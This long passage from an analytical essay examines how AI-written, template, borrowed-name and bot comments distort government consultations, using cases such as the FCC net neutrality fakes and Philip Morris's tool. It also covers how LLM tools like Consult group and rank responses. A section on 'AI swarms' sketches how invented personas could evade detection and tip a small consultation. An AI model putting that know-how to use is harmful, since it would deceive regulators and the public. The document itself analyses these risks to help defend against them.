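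Comments do affect rules in other ways. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 US agencies. When a comment dealt with the same matter as a provision the agency had added, the provision took up wording from the comment 26% of the time. For provisions the agency had modified, the figure was 11%. These figures leave out everything the agency declined to change, so they overstate a typical comment's chances. Love's study of 854 federal rules, described in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

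The evidence suggests that an agency is more likely to act on a specific, usable point than on a large number of letters. This limits the harm from an unrepresentative response. Balla et al. (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, concluded that mass comments were not a crisis and knew of no evidence of widespread harm to the substance of rules. But at that time officials, rather than language models, decided how much weight to give identical letters.

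### The case for campaigns

Critics of letter-writing campaigns often point out that the letters contain little information. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found a huge gap between individuals, who tended to send mass comments with little new information, and organised interests. The Center for Progressive Reform replies that using someone else's wording is no reason to dismiss a comment. Companies pay professionals to draft their comments, and nobody concludes that the companies don't mean them. A person who signs a template is also using someone else's words to express her own view.

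Campaigns can also show how strongly people feel, which a simple poll misses. Suppose each of the 30% who oppose the plan would lose £1,000 and each of the 70% who support it would gain £50. For every 100 people, the losses would total £30,000 and the gains £3,500. A poll would show 70% in favour, but the council's letters, 81% of them against, would be a better guide to whether the plan does more harm than good.

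The more effort a letter takes, the stronger the evidence that its sender cares about the outcome. Someone who spends £20 worth of time on a letter must care at least that much, but someone who spends 12p might hardly care at all. If everyone uses AI to write letters, the mail comes closer to a fair headcount, but each letter is weaker evidence of how strongly its sender feels.

A large number of comments can also draw an agency's attention to people it has overlooked. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* uses 42 million comments and the policies of 40 US agencies to study concerns about whether pollution and other burdens fall unfairly on some communities. Agencies were more likely to address these concerns when comments had raised them, and more likely still when more groups and individuals had done so, even after accounting for total public attention. The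 *Conclusion* of the same project, however, finds that where an agency had already addressed the subject in its proposal, rules with more comments were less likely to change, perhaps because the agency had expected the scrutiny. These findings are associations, but they are the best sign that volume can matter when comments raise a particular concern.

The argument from inequality is that people without lobbyists can influence policy only through their numbers. Spangher and colleagues found that law firms put 67% of their claims in legal terms and industry put 63% in economic terms, the kinds of argument agencies find hardest to ignore. Individuals' concerns were spread much more widely, and only about one in ten of their comments was technical.

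Most campaigns come from people who have an organisation behind them. In *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?*, Prasad breaks down Balla's data and attributes 411 of 691 campaigns to environmental advocacy groups and 198 to agriculture, energy and other industries. The large environmental groups have their own lawyers. Campaigns probably narrow the gap between these groups and business, but they do much less for people nobody has organised, and counting letters makes those people look indifferent.

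### What an AI reader can learn from volume

A language model that reads all the messages can list the distinct points and report how many people made each one. It can show that 400 letters about contaminated wells come from the same valley. If every message is genuine, it can also give the minimum number of people who cared enough to write.

An AI model, however capable, can't determine from letters alone what share of the public agrees with them. If 81,000 people in a country of 50 million write to oppose a plan and 19,000 write to support it, the letters show only that between 0.16% and 99.96% of the population opposes it. Any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who didn't write. Meng makes the general point that a sample can't directly reveal its own *ρ*, the correlation between responding and holding a given opinion, because everyone in it responded.

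Adjusting responses for age or region, as pollsters do, helps only if those characteristics explain who writes. If 30% of every age group opposes the plan, and opponents of every age are ten times as likely to write as everyone else, 81% of the letters will oppose it both before and after adjusting for age. Most consultations also don't collect the personal details needed to make the adjustment.

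An AI model can't reliably judge how strongly people feel from the letters they send. Officials could once take a long personal letter as a sign of effort, but a chatbot can now produce one in seconds. The number of letters is also an unreliable measure. If 10,000 people write, they could be a tenth of a group of 100,000 who care a great deal, or a hundredth of a group of a million who care much less. The number also depends on how hard an organiser pushed people to write.

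Having a model write comments on behalf of the people who didn't respond may not fill the gap. Spangher and colleagues tested something close to this by asking several models to comment on 558 sets of proposals and comparing the results with real people's comments. Only about 18–30% of the models' claims matched one that a real commenter had made. The models rarely opposed a proposal outright, and most agreed least with labour unions. Telling them to write as particular kinds of people didn't solve the problem. Newer models may do better, but because the test compares them only with people who chose to comment, even a perfect score wouldn't show whether they could represent those who didn't.

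The wording of a summary can hide all this. "81% of responses opposed the plan" is accurate, but a busy official may remember it as "81% of people", particularly if the figure is at the top of the page. Corcoran expects AI to give agencies a better overall picture of the interests at stake but to reduce their attention to individual comments and minority positions. Ranking points by how often they occur would have this effect. It would put the engineer's objection last because only one person made it, although it may be the only one that legally requires an answer. An agency can avoid this by having the model list points by what they would change in the rule and report the counts separately, as a description of who wrote in. If it needs to know what the public wants, it will have to ask people who didn't write, for instance by choosing them at random.

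## How fabricated and borrowed voices distort the record

Even when every letter is genuine, the people who write to an agency may differ from those who don't. If some letters don't come from the people named on them, the agency also can't tell who wrote in. Organisers practised astroturfing, which means presenting a sponsored campaign as spontaneous public opinion, long before AI. A letter can be false in several ways, and some letters that officials and journalists call fake express a real person's views.

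### What can be false about a letter

Suppose a council gets a letter opposing a new bus lane, signed "Jane Smith, 12 Mill Lane". Jane may have signed a campaign's template or asked a chatbot to put her opinion into words. A campaign may have used her name without asking her, or she may not exist.

| Kind of letter | Does the sender exist? | Did she agree to send it? | Did she write the words? |
|---|---|---|---|
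| Template | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-assisted | Yes | Yes | Partly or not at all |
| Borrowed name | Yes | No | No |
| Invented person | No | No | No |

Template letters and AI-assisted letters can both be legitimate, because Jane holds the opinion and chose to send the letter. A California bill similarly bans using AI to pose as a real person but lets people use it to improve their own letters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). An AI-assisted letter can still mislead if the chatbot adds claims Jane doesn't believe, or if officials take its unique wording as a sign that she thought of the argument herself.

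When a letter is signed with a borrowed or invented name, the person named either never decided to sign it or doesn't exist. Computer scientists use the term "Sybil attack" for what happens when someone controls many such false identities and gets the agency to count them as separate people.

An agency that examines only the text is relying on the feature in the last column of the table, where the four kinds of letter are most alike. Five hundred identical letters could come from 500 union members or from one computer program, and 500 fluent, varied letters could come from 500 people with chatbots or from one person with a chatbot.

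Even a perfect detector of AI writing couldn't separate real letters from fabricated ones. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 letters. Real people wrote 5,000 unaided and 4,000 with a chatbot, and one campaign used a chatbot to write the other 1,000 under invented names. If the agency threw out all 5,000 letters the detector flagged, it would discard four letters from real people for every fake. The detector would also miss any fakes that a person had typed once and copied. The Legal Ombudsman found AI in 51% of complaint files, which suggests that this much honest use of chatbots is plausible.

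A dispute over an EU consultation on tobacco taxes shows the limits of judging responses by their text. Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback* reports that a European Commission official was concerned about thousands of largely anonymous responses that arrived in the final hours, and about some that appeared to misuse the names of public health experts. A writer in The Critic replied that Clearing the Air, a website that favours vaping as an alternative to smoking, had analysed the responses with language models and found very little repeated text and no suspicious surges. The two sides contradict each other about timing, which the timestamps could settle. The lack of repeated text is much weaker evidence against bots than it would have been ten years ago, because a chatbot can now reword a message as often as its user likes. Text analysis also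 can't show whether a health expert sent the response that carries her name, but contacting her could.

### Real people, a company's words

In 2026 the European Commission asked for views on tightening two directives on tobacco products and their advertising. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), about 88,000 responses arrived in a month, while similar consultations usually draw fewer than 1,000. The Dutch broadcasters NOS and KRO-NCRV analysed more than 65,000 of them. They concluded that AI had written 22,500, or 35%, and that most of these came from a tool run by the cigarette maker Philip Morris International.

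Posters with a scannable code in tobacconists' shops and emails to customers led people to a website that mentioned Philip Morris only in small print. Visitors said whether they smoked, which products they used, and which of eleven "important aspects" mattered to them. Ten of the eleven were arguments against stricter rules. The tool then wrote a first-person response, ready to submit to the Commission. In at least 50 cases, it added an argument against regulation that the user hadn't chosen.

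DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026) called the results fake "citizen" responses. Philip Morris replied that it was committed to "facilitating participation" (Torbidoni, 2026). "Fake" goes too far for most of these responses, because people apparently went to the site, chose their objections and decided to submit the text, and smokers have an obvious reason to oppose stricter rules. Responses with added arguments do misstate what their senders said, but only 50 of the 22,500, about 0.2%, are known to contain them.

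The menu probably distorted the consultation more than the added arguments did. Someone who wanted tougher rules was unlikely to use a website advertised at a tobacconist's, so the menu may not have changed which side many people took, but it determined which reasons the Commission would read. Eleven boxes allow at most 2¹¹ − 1, or 2,047, different selections, so the 22,500 responses must repeat many of the same combinations in different words. They contain the company's eleven stock points, plus whatever users said about their own habits. As a measure of preferences, they show that 22,500 people, many of them customers, accepted the company's invitation.

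The Dutch advertising watchdog objected on other grounds. It found that the campaign fell under the ban on tobacco advertising because Philip Morris had paid for a tool whose output praised alternative tobacco products. Tobacco Reporter's *Dutch Regulator Rules on PMI's EU Consultation Campaign* (2026) explains that calling the campaign public consultation didn't exempt it. The ruling doesn't mean that the responses were insincere. In a parliamentary motion, *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s* (2026), Synhaeve complained that such tools use citizens to pass on the manufacturer's commercial position, and noted that British American Tobacco had a similar tool.

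*How Cyborg Propaganda Reshapes Collective Action* (Jonas Kunst and colleagues, 2026) uses "cyborg propaganda" to mean campaigns that combine real, verified people with AI-written text. In the full version, an app gives each supporter a differently worded message to post under her own name. AI also monitors public reaction, and the organisers use the results to adjust the next round of messages. The paper is mainly about social media, but the method works just as well on an agency's inbox. The Philip Morris tool also gave real people their own text, but it is unknown whether the company adjusted its arguments along the way.

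When every supporter in a campaign sends a different letter, the campaign can look like thousands of people who each reached the same view independently. Checking identities doesn't reveal the coordination, because the senders are who they say they are.

Kunst and colleagues leave open whether this is good or bad for democracy. It could give scattered people a combined voice they would otherwise lack, as a trade union does, or it could make them stand-ins for whoever writes the instructions. Much depends on whether the organiser is open about its role. If Philip Morris had put its name at the top of each response, little about the responses would have been false, and the Commission could have treated them as it would a petition with 22,500 signatures.

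### Eighteen million fake comments at the FCC

The largest documented case of false comments mixed borrowed names with invented ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

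About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry paid for. The industry hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details. James said in a statement quoted by WBFO (2021) that these firms drew people to their websites with "freebies", took their identities and made up responses for them. The lead generators earned more than $4 million for this, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), which works out at about 50 cents a comment.

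Three of the firms, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million, which covered penalties and the return of profits. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. But a client that buys comments by the million has little reason to ask how its supplier gets them, and a supplier with a quota can fill it faster without asking people.

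Another 9.3 million fake comments opposed repeal, and these used invented names. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million of them to what was apparently one college student in California. He did this five years before ChatGPT and didn't need a language model, because an ordinary program can repeatedly fill in a web form with made-up names.

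The two sets of fakes almost cancelled out when counted, with 48% of them for repeal and 52% against. If the FCC had deleted every comment whose name and address matched no real person, it would have removed the invented people but kept the borrowed names. The remaining 8.5 million fakes, all for repeal, would have made up about two-thirds of the 12.7 million comments left. When each side mainly uses a different kind of fake, a filter that catches only one kind can therefore distort the count more than having no filter.

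The fake comments probably didn't decide the policy. Ajit Pai, who chaired the FCC, already supported repealing the net neutrality rules, and comments aren't votes. But the fake comments made it harder to find the roughly 4 million others, and they put political opinions on the public record under the names of people who might never find out.

### The emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. Most items on the board's agenda draw a handful of comments, but the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules and rejected them 7 to 5. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood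 of comments* (2026) traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who had hired CiviClick, didn't answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

Some of the coverage conflates three separate questions: whether AI wrote the emails, whether the people named on them had agreed, and whether the emails changed the vote. Government Technology ran an early version of the newspaper's story under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, although neither AI's role nor the emails' effect on the vote is settled.

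It is plausible but unproven that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick calls itself an AI-powered platform, and Futurism found that it advertises an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text. After the story came out, its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI didn't write the letters in this campaign. He said the company uses AI for such letters in other campaigns, and in parts of its software that help clients describe what they are asking people to do. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, told Canary Media that he was highly sceptical of the denial. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but didn't conclude that AI had written them. Consent matters more than whether AI was used, because people who agreed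 to an AI-written email took part in the consultation, while people whose names were used without permission did not, even if a human wrote the email.

The agency's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that five replied, and that two of them confirmed sending a letter while three knew nothing about it. Mary Nichols, a former chair of California's Air Resources Board, called the comments fake in the Los Angeles Times and wrote that a majority of those who replied had denied writing, which is accurate but refers to only three people.

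Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample of all the senders, their three denials would be compatible with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the emails lacking consent, at the 95% confidence level. But the sample wasn't random, because people chose whether to reply. Someone who had never written might be more likely to answer out of alarm, or to delete the agency's message as spam. Among the 172 people contacted, the share who hadn't agreed could be as low as 2% (the three who said so) or as high as 99% (everyone but the two who confirmed). The agency rightly called the result inconclusive. Contacting 172 people would have been enough to estimate the share to within about 7.5 percentage points if the staff had picked them at random and all of them had answered truthfully.

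Clevinger suggested that the three might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. People do forget a form they filled in with two clicks. He also said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people. About 4% of them would have had to respond to produce 20,000 messages, which is believable for a well-targeted campaign. But he declined to explain how the company had found the senders or produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements. Staff also noticed that several emails came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and that one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had drafted. A shared address doesn't prove much, because advocacy software often sends messages on its users' behalf. The misdirected thanks suggest that whoever produced that email was careless, but that could have been a real supporter.

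People elsewhere have also denied sending messages that carried their names. In North Carolina, another campaign used CiviClick to send county commissioners emails supporting a gas pipeline. Two commissioners replied and found that the constituents named on the emails hadn't sent them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a business group used a different platform, Speak4, to campaign against air-quality rules, and ten people told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that they hadn't written the letters sent in their names. The group denied using AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company funded the group, which claimed victory when regulators recommended delaying the rules. Ten denials are too many to put down to forgetfulness, and they make it more believable that names were also used without permission in Southern California, though they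 don't show how often.

People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. In Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored interview, Klink and Clevinger also presented the campaign as a success, and Klink said that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". Klink's claim is weaker evidence because a consultant can use it to win clients, while the people inside the agency had nothing to sell.

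But board members had other reasons to vote no. The US attorney for the area had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. A federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings two years earlier. Almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, by Klink's count. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. Janet Nguyen, a board member who voted no, said the rules would make household appliances more expensive.

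The rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted no had voted yes. The 20,000 emails may have swayed two members, particularly if they answered to voters in the places the emails seemed to come from. It is just as possible that the emails gave members an excuse for a decision they had already made.

### The UK's vaping bots

In October 2023 the UK government opened a consultation on whether to ban cigarette sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards and restrict vapes, including disposable ones. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. Officials excluded 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots and analysed the remaining 27,921.

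Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath analysed the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) reports that 79.6% of the valid responses backed the restrictions on disposable vapes. If officials had counted every response, support would have dropped to about 19%, assuming every valid respondent answered that question and every bot opposed the restrictions.

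Far fewer bots could have reversed the apparent majority. If *n* genuine people respond and a share *s* of them support a proposal, an attacker needs *n*(2*s* − 1) opposing fake responses to make the result look evenly split. Here that is 27,921 × 0.592, or about 16,500. If the department had missed one bot in five, most responses would have seemed to oppose a measure that about four in five genuine respondents supported.

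Headlines blamed "AI bots", and IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* described the episode as apparently the first documented case of large-scale AI interference in a public health consultation. But *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes the paper as describing "large-scale, automated interference", which need not involve AI. The government's description of how it found the fakes refers to automated programs and doesn't mention AI.

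The evidence doesn't support the AI label either. According to the government, many responses were duplicates, arriving at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses. The data also didn't fit the path that a person filling in the form by hand would follow. IBTimes UK mentions heavily duplicated wording, but the duplicates seem to have been answers rather than prose. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı* reports that the bots answered only multiple-choice questions, and that all but two of the responses were aimed at the one question about disposable vapes. A short program can tick the same box 90,000 times, and since a language model is most useful for making each response look different, the repetition is, if anything, evidence that nobody used one. Someone might have used AI to write the program, but nothing published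 so far shows it.

If officials blame AI for what happened, they may buy software to detect AI writing, but that software would have found nothing in 90,000 ticked boxes. The problem was that the form accepted thousands of answers from the same few connections.

Nobody knows who was behind the bots. Maani and Gilmore say that the scale and consistency suggest coordination, and that tobacco companies have used recruitment drives and postcards to swamp earlier consultations with favourable responses. But they say they can't establish that the bots had a commercial origin. That history makes the industry a reasonable suspect, but one determined person could have run the bots, as the student in the net neutrality case showed.

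The Department of Health and Social Care says its controls worked, and they evidently did against this attack. The ban on disposable vapes took effect in June 2025. However, the department could count only the bots it detected, and the 27,921 responses it kept may include some from bots that varied their answers and used separate connections, which a check for duplicates wouldn't reveal. Maani and Gilmore warn that consultations run by bodies with fewer resources may be at greater risk.

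### Two experiments before ChatGPT

If the UK bots had also written text, officials might not have recognised it as machine-written. Researchers had tested whether people could recognise text from much weaker models.

In October 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, wrote a program that submitted public comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It wrote them with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that he had trained further on past comments about similar plans. The US government website accepted all 1,001 of the program's comments, which made up about 55% of the 1,810 the plan received. Weiss then told the agency which ones were his so that it could disregard them. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), he reported that people asked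 to tell his comments from real ones were right about half the time, no better than chance.

In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe testing whether legislators' offices could tell machine-written emails from human ones. In 2020, they sent 32,398 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators on six issues, including guns and health care. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, the successor to Weiss's model, wrote the rest. If the offices could tell the difference, they should have answered GPT-3's emails much less often, but the gap in response rates was under two percentage points.

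A reply is a modest measure of success, because a legislator's staff may send a standard answer to almost anything. The experiment didn't test whether the emails changed anyone's position. Weiss's readers also weren't trained officials, who might notice that a comment gets the details of a programme wrong. But both experiments used models that are now very outdated, and the text is the part of a fake letter that has improved most since. Neither experiment needed a sophisticated method to deliver its letters, and Weiss's program submitted its comments through the same form everyone else used.

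### AI swarms

The UK bots were identifiable because they all behaved alike. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Daniel Schroeder and colleagues (2026) expect the next generation to operate in "swarms", groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their own identities and memories while working towards a shared goal. The personas vary their style, respond to what people say to them, and need little human supervision.

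An operator might invent a retired nurse, a shopkeeper and a student, each with a local address, to respond to a consultation. For a year beforehand, these personas would post in neighbourhood groups about potholes and school places. When the consultation opened, each would respond on a different day, through a different connection, with an argument that suited its invented background. Some might support part of the proposal to make the pattern look natural. Officials would find no duplicate responses or burst of traffic, and anyone who looked up the nurse would find a history of ordinary posts.

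Creating a convincing persona takes more work than filling in a form. Language models make the text nearly free, but an operator still needs separate email accounts and internet connections, and perhaps phone numbers, which would make 90,000 personas expensive. Distorting a small consultation would take fewer. Nine of the ten randomly chosen tax rules that GAO examined had 129 comments or fewer. If 129 real people respond and split 60% to 40% in favour, 26 fake opponents would produce a tie. One person could plausibly run 26 careful personas, and each could also raise a different technical objection that the agency had to answer.

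Schroeder and colleagues are mostly forecasting. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a swarm like this in a government consultation, and the cases investigators have exposed used cruder methods. This is only weak reassurance, because investigators found those cases through mistakes that a swarm would avoid.

A swarm could also influence a consultation without submitting anything to it. People judge what is normal partly by what their neighbours seem to think, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that many personas agreeing with one another can create a false impression of consensus. If the nurse and the shopkeeper persuade 500 residents that everyone in town is against the bus lane, some will write to the council. Their letters will be sincere, in their own names and perhaps in their own words, so the council could not tell from the letters or the senders' identities that a swarm had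 prompted them.

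## How a language model reads thousands of messages, and how it can be misled

An agency that uses a large language model to read its mail usually splits the work into steps rather than asking for a summary of every letter at once. Software removes duplicates, then a model proposes a list of themes and assigns each letter to one or more of them. A model or an official writes a summary, and people check some or all of the result. Each step works from what the previous one kept, so a point lost at one step is unlikely to reappear.

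### Removing duplicates

A program can easily find exact copies by comparing letters character by character. When people have edited a template, the program has to measure how similar the letters are. A common method splits each letter into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs that two letters share by the number of distinct runs across both.

A 200-word template contains 196 runs of five consecutive words. If a supporter adds 20 words at the end, her letter contains 216 runs and shares 196 of them with the template, a similarity of 0.91. An agency that groups letters with a similarity above 0.8 would put hers with the other copies. If a chatbot rewrites the whole template, the two versions may share almost no runs, and their similarity falls close to zero even though they make the same points.

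A language model can instead compare letters by meaning. It turns each letter into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Reworded copies of a template therefore get similar embeddings, but so do letters from people who made the same point independently. The 22,500 AI-written responses to the European tobacco consultation would probably form a few dense clusters, which might also include letters from smokers who had never seen Philip Morris's tool.

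Removing duplicates can also remove information. If officials read only one copy of a template letter, they could miss 20 words that a supporter added to hers, which might be the only part that describes something she saw herself. A careful agency would strip out the shared text and keep the additions.

### How Consult finds themes

The UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence built a tool called Consult to find themes in consultation responses and label each response with them. Manual analysis can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an official description of the tool.

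Officials who analyze responses by hand usually draft a list of themes from a sample, then read and label every response. Consult uses all the responses to draft a long list of themes for each question, then condenses it. Officials can merge, split, add or rename themes before a model assigns the responses to them.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which drew about 2,000 responses. Six officials divided the answers among themselves and corrected Consult's labels by ticking or unticking boxes. The evaluation then compared the original and corrected labels using the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of Consult's labels that the officials kept, and recall, the share of the officials' final labels that Consult had found.

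F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an official thinks an answer fits themes A and C, and Consult chose only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Consult's average F1 was 0.76, and the officials left its labels unchanged for 60% of answers. In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical labels 62% of the time. People disagree with each other about themes almost as often as they disagree with Consult, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

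The Scottish comparison may still overstate how well Consult performed, because the officials started from its labels instead of a blank form. An official who accepted every label without reading the answers would have given the tool a perfect score. The timings suggest that the officials did read them, since the answers they finished in under five seconds averaged 12 words and those that took over a minute averaged 138. But a reader who sees a plausible label may accept it even if she wouldn't have chosen it herself. Blind testing avoids this problem. In its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, the UK Department for Transport compared a similar tool, developed with the Alan Turing Institute, with human analysis both blind and in live use.

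### Points that fit no theme

Consult's most serious weakness in the Scottish test was its handling of answers that gave reasons outside the agreed themes. It could label these answers "Other", but it used that label 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where officials added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which means Consult had wrongly labelled those answers as giving no reason.

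Officials sometimes used "Other" for a generally negative answer, or because they had overlooked a theme already on the list, so not all 793 cases were new ideas. When they looked at the answers again, they often felt that Consult's original long list had covered them. So the tool had found many of these themes at the start, but these themes were lost when the list was shortened. Makinson and colleagues suggest keeping more of the long list. That would probably help with themes that dozens of people raised, but less with a point that only one person made.

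Suppose the engineer who found an error in a safety calculation writes to such a consultation. Consult might wrongly label her letter "No Reason Given". It might also label it "Concerns about safety", which would be correct but would group her letter with those from people who are merely nervous. An official who reads only the theme counts would never learn about the error. The F1 score can't capture this loss because it measures only whether the label fits.

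### Fifty thousand responses in two hours

Consult's largest reported job was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales in 2025. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about half a penny per response, much less than the 12p that Loosemore thought it would cost an AI agent to write a tax appeal. The £240 doesn't include staff time, but it suggests that the cost of running a model won't limit how much mail an agency can sort.

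The government also compared Consult with two groups of experts. Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This isn't a fair comparison, because Consult had two chances to find a match and each group had only one. If agreement means choosing exactly the same labels, Consult could match one group but not the other only when the groups differed, which was 45% of the time. So it matched both groups between 38% and 55% of the time, and on average it agreed with a single group between about 61% and 69% of the time.

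That is still higher than 55%. The F1 scores, which are a fairer comparison, also favour Consult. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. On ordinary answers, it seems to agree with an expert at least as well as another expert would. Agreement isn't quite the same as accuracy, because a tool that always chose the most typical reading of an answer would agree with most people most of the time but be wrong whenever the unusual reading was right.

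The 22 hours of checking can't have covered every answer. The median check in Scotland took 23 seconds per answer. At that pace, 22 hours is enough to check about 3,400 answers, or 7% of the total if 50,000 people gave one answer each. The real share was probably lower, because the Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* covers 73 questions and many people must have answered more than one.

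A random sample of 3,400 answers is large enough to estimate Consult's error rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, but any particular answer still has a 93% chance of going unchecked. The Commission's team reduced this risk for some senders by also reading stakeholders' responses in detail. They would have read an engineer's response this way if she wrote for her professional body, but might not have if she wrote as a private citizen.

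DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, has said that officials will always review Consult's themes and how it sorts responses into them. The Scottish officials also wanted a human check, but they hoped to review only a share of the answers in future. That is reasonable, because much of the saving disappears if someone has to read everything. But whoever chooses the sample also decides which kinds of error a reviewer can find.

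### How repetition turns into importance

Makinson and colleagues care more about the ranking of themes than about exact counts, because they think the ranking is the main influence on policy recommendations. They found that correcting Consult's labels had a negligible effect on the ranking. Themes moved by about one place or less on average, though a few moved by four or five.

Even a small change in the counts can matter if it changes which theme ranks first. On the consultation's second question, Consult put theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. After the officials' corrections, B led with 329 and A had 250. An official reading the whole list would hardly notice this change, but it would alter the answer given to a minister who asked for the public's main concern.

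A campaign could change the ranking in these counts with few letters. The eighth-place theme had 21 mentions after correction, and the fourth-place theme had 74. If 54 more people had raised the eighth theme, it would have moved up to fourth. That is less than 3% of the roughly 2,000 responses, and all 54 could be real people with sincere opinions.

Repetition also helps a point before anyone ranks it. A model that condenses a long list of themes is more likely to keep one that hundreds of people raised, so a campaign's point can become its own theme while a single writer's point is merged into another. The summary then tends to give common themes more space. An official may take the campaign's separate heading, high position and several sentences as signs of importance, although they all result from the number of letters.

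Reporting the counts separately would help, especially if officials judged how much each theme matters to the decision before seeing how many people raised it.

### What summaries leave out

Consult's evaluation mainly tests labels. To test summaries, researchers need to know whether the people who wrote the letters would recognise their own views in a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a dataset built for this purpose. Three hundred people in the US wrote opinions on each of ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs and tipping, for a total of 3,000. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of different subsets of these opinions.

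The researchers recruited another 4,500 people to judge the summaries. Each person first wrote an opinion on the question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers could use it. Each also compared it with a second summary. Having people rate every summary in the main test would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained a small model called DeliberationJudge to predict people's ratings and used it to score 18 language models.

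The models' overall scores differed little, ranging from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that. The largest main test used only 300 opinions, so it doesn't show what happens with 50,000. The paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but its analysis of input order found no meaningful effect. Developers have since replaced the strongest of the 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so the scores may be out of date.

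For two of the subjects, tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions per subject and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries were worse at representing people who said it did. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the original rating scale, and slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models.

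The researchers also used embeddings to find opinions that were unusual in content, whether or not the writer felt in a minority. For example, one person argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. The people who felt they were in a minority and those with unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10%. For groups picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 or 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

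Any short summary, including one written by a person, will lose some minority views. A sentence about the most common view represents hundreds of people, while a sentence about the tariffs-and-race argument represents one. The benchmark includes no human-written summaries, so it can't show whether officials would do better. People who felt they were in a minority tended to express themselves less confidently, which would make their opinions harder for anyone to summarise. DeliberationJudge may also be worse at recognising unusual opinions when they appear in a summary. But the gap appears under two quite different definitions of a minority, so it is less likely to come from one faulty measure.

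### Using a model to check a model

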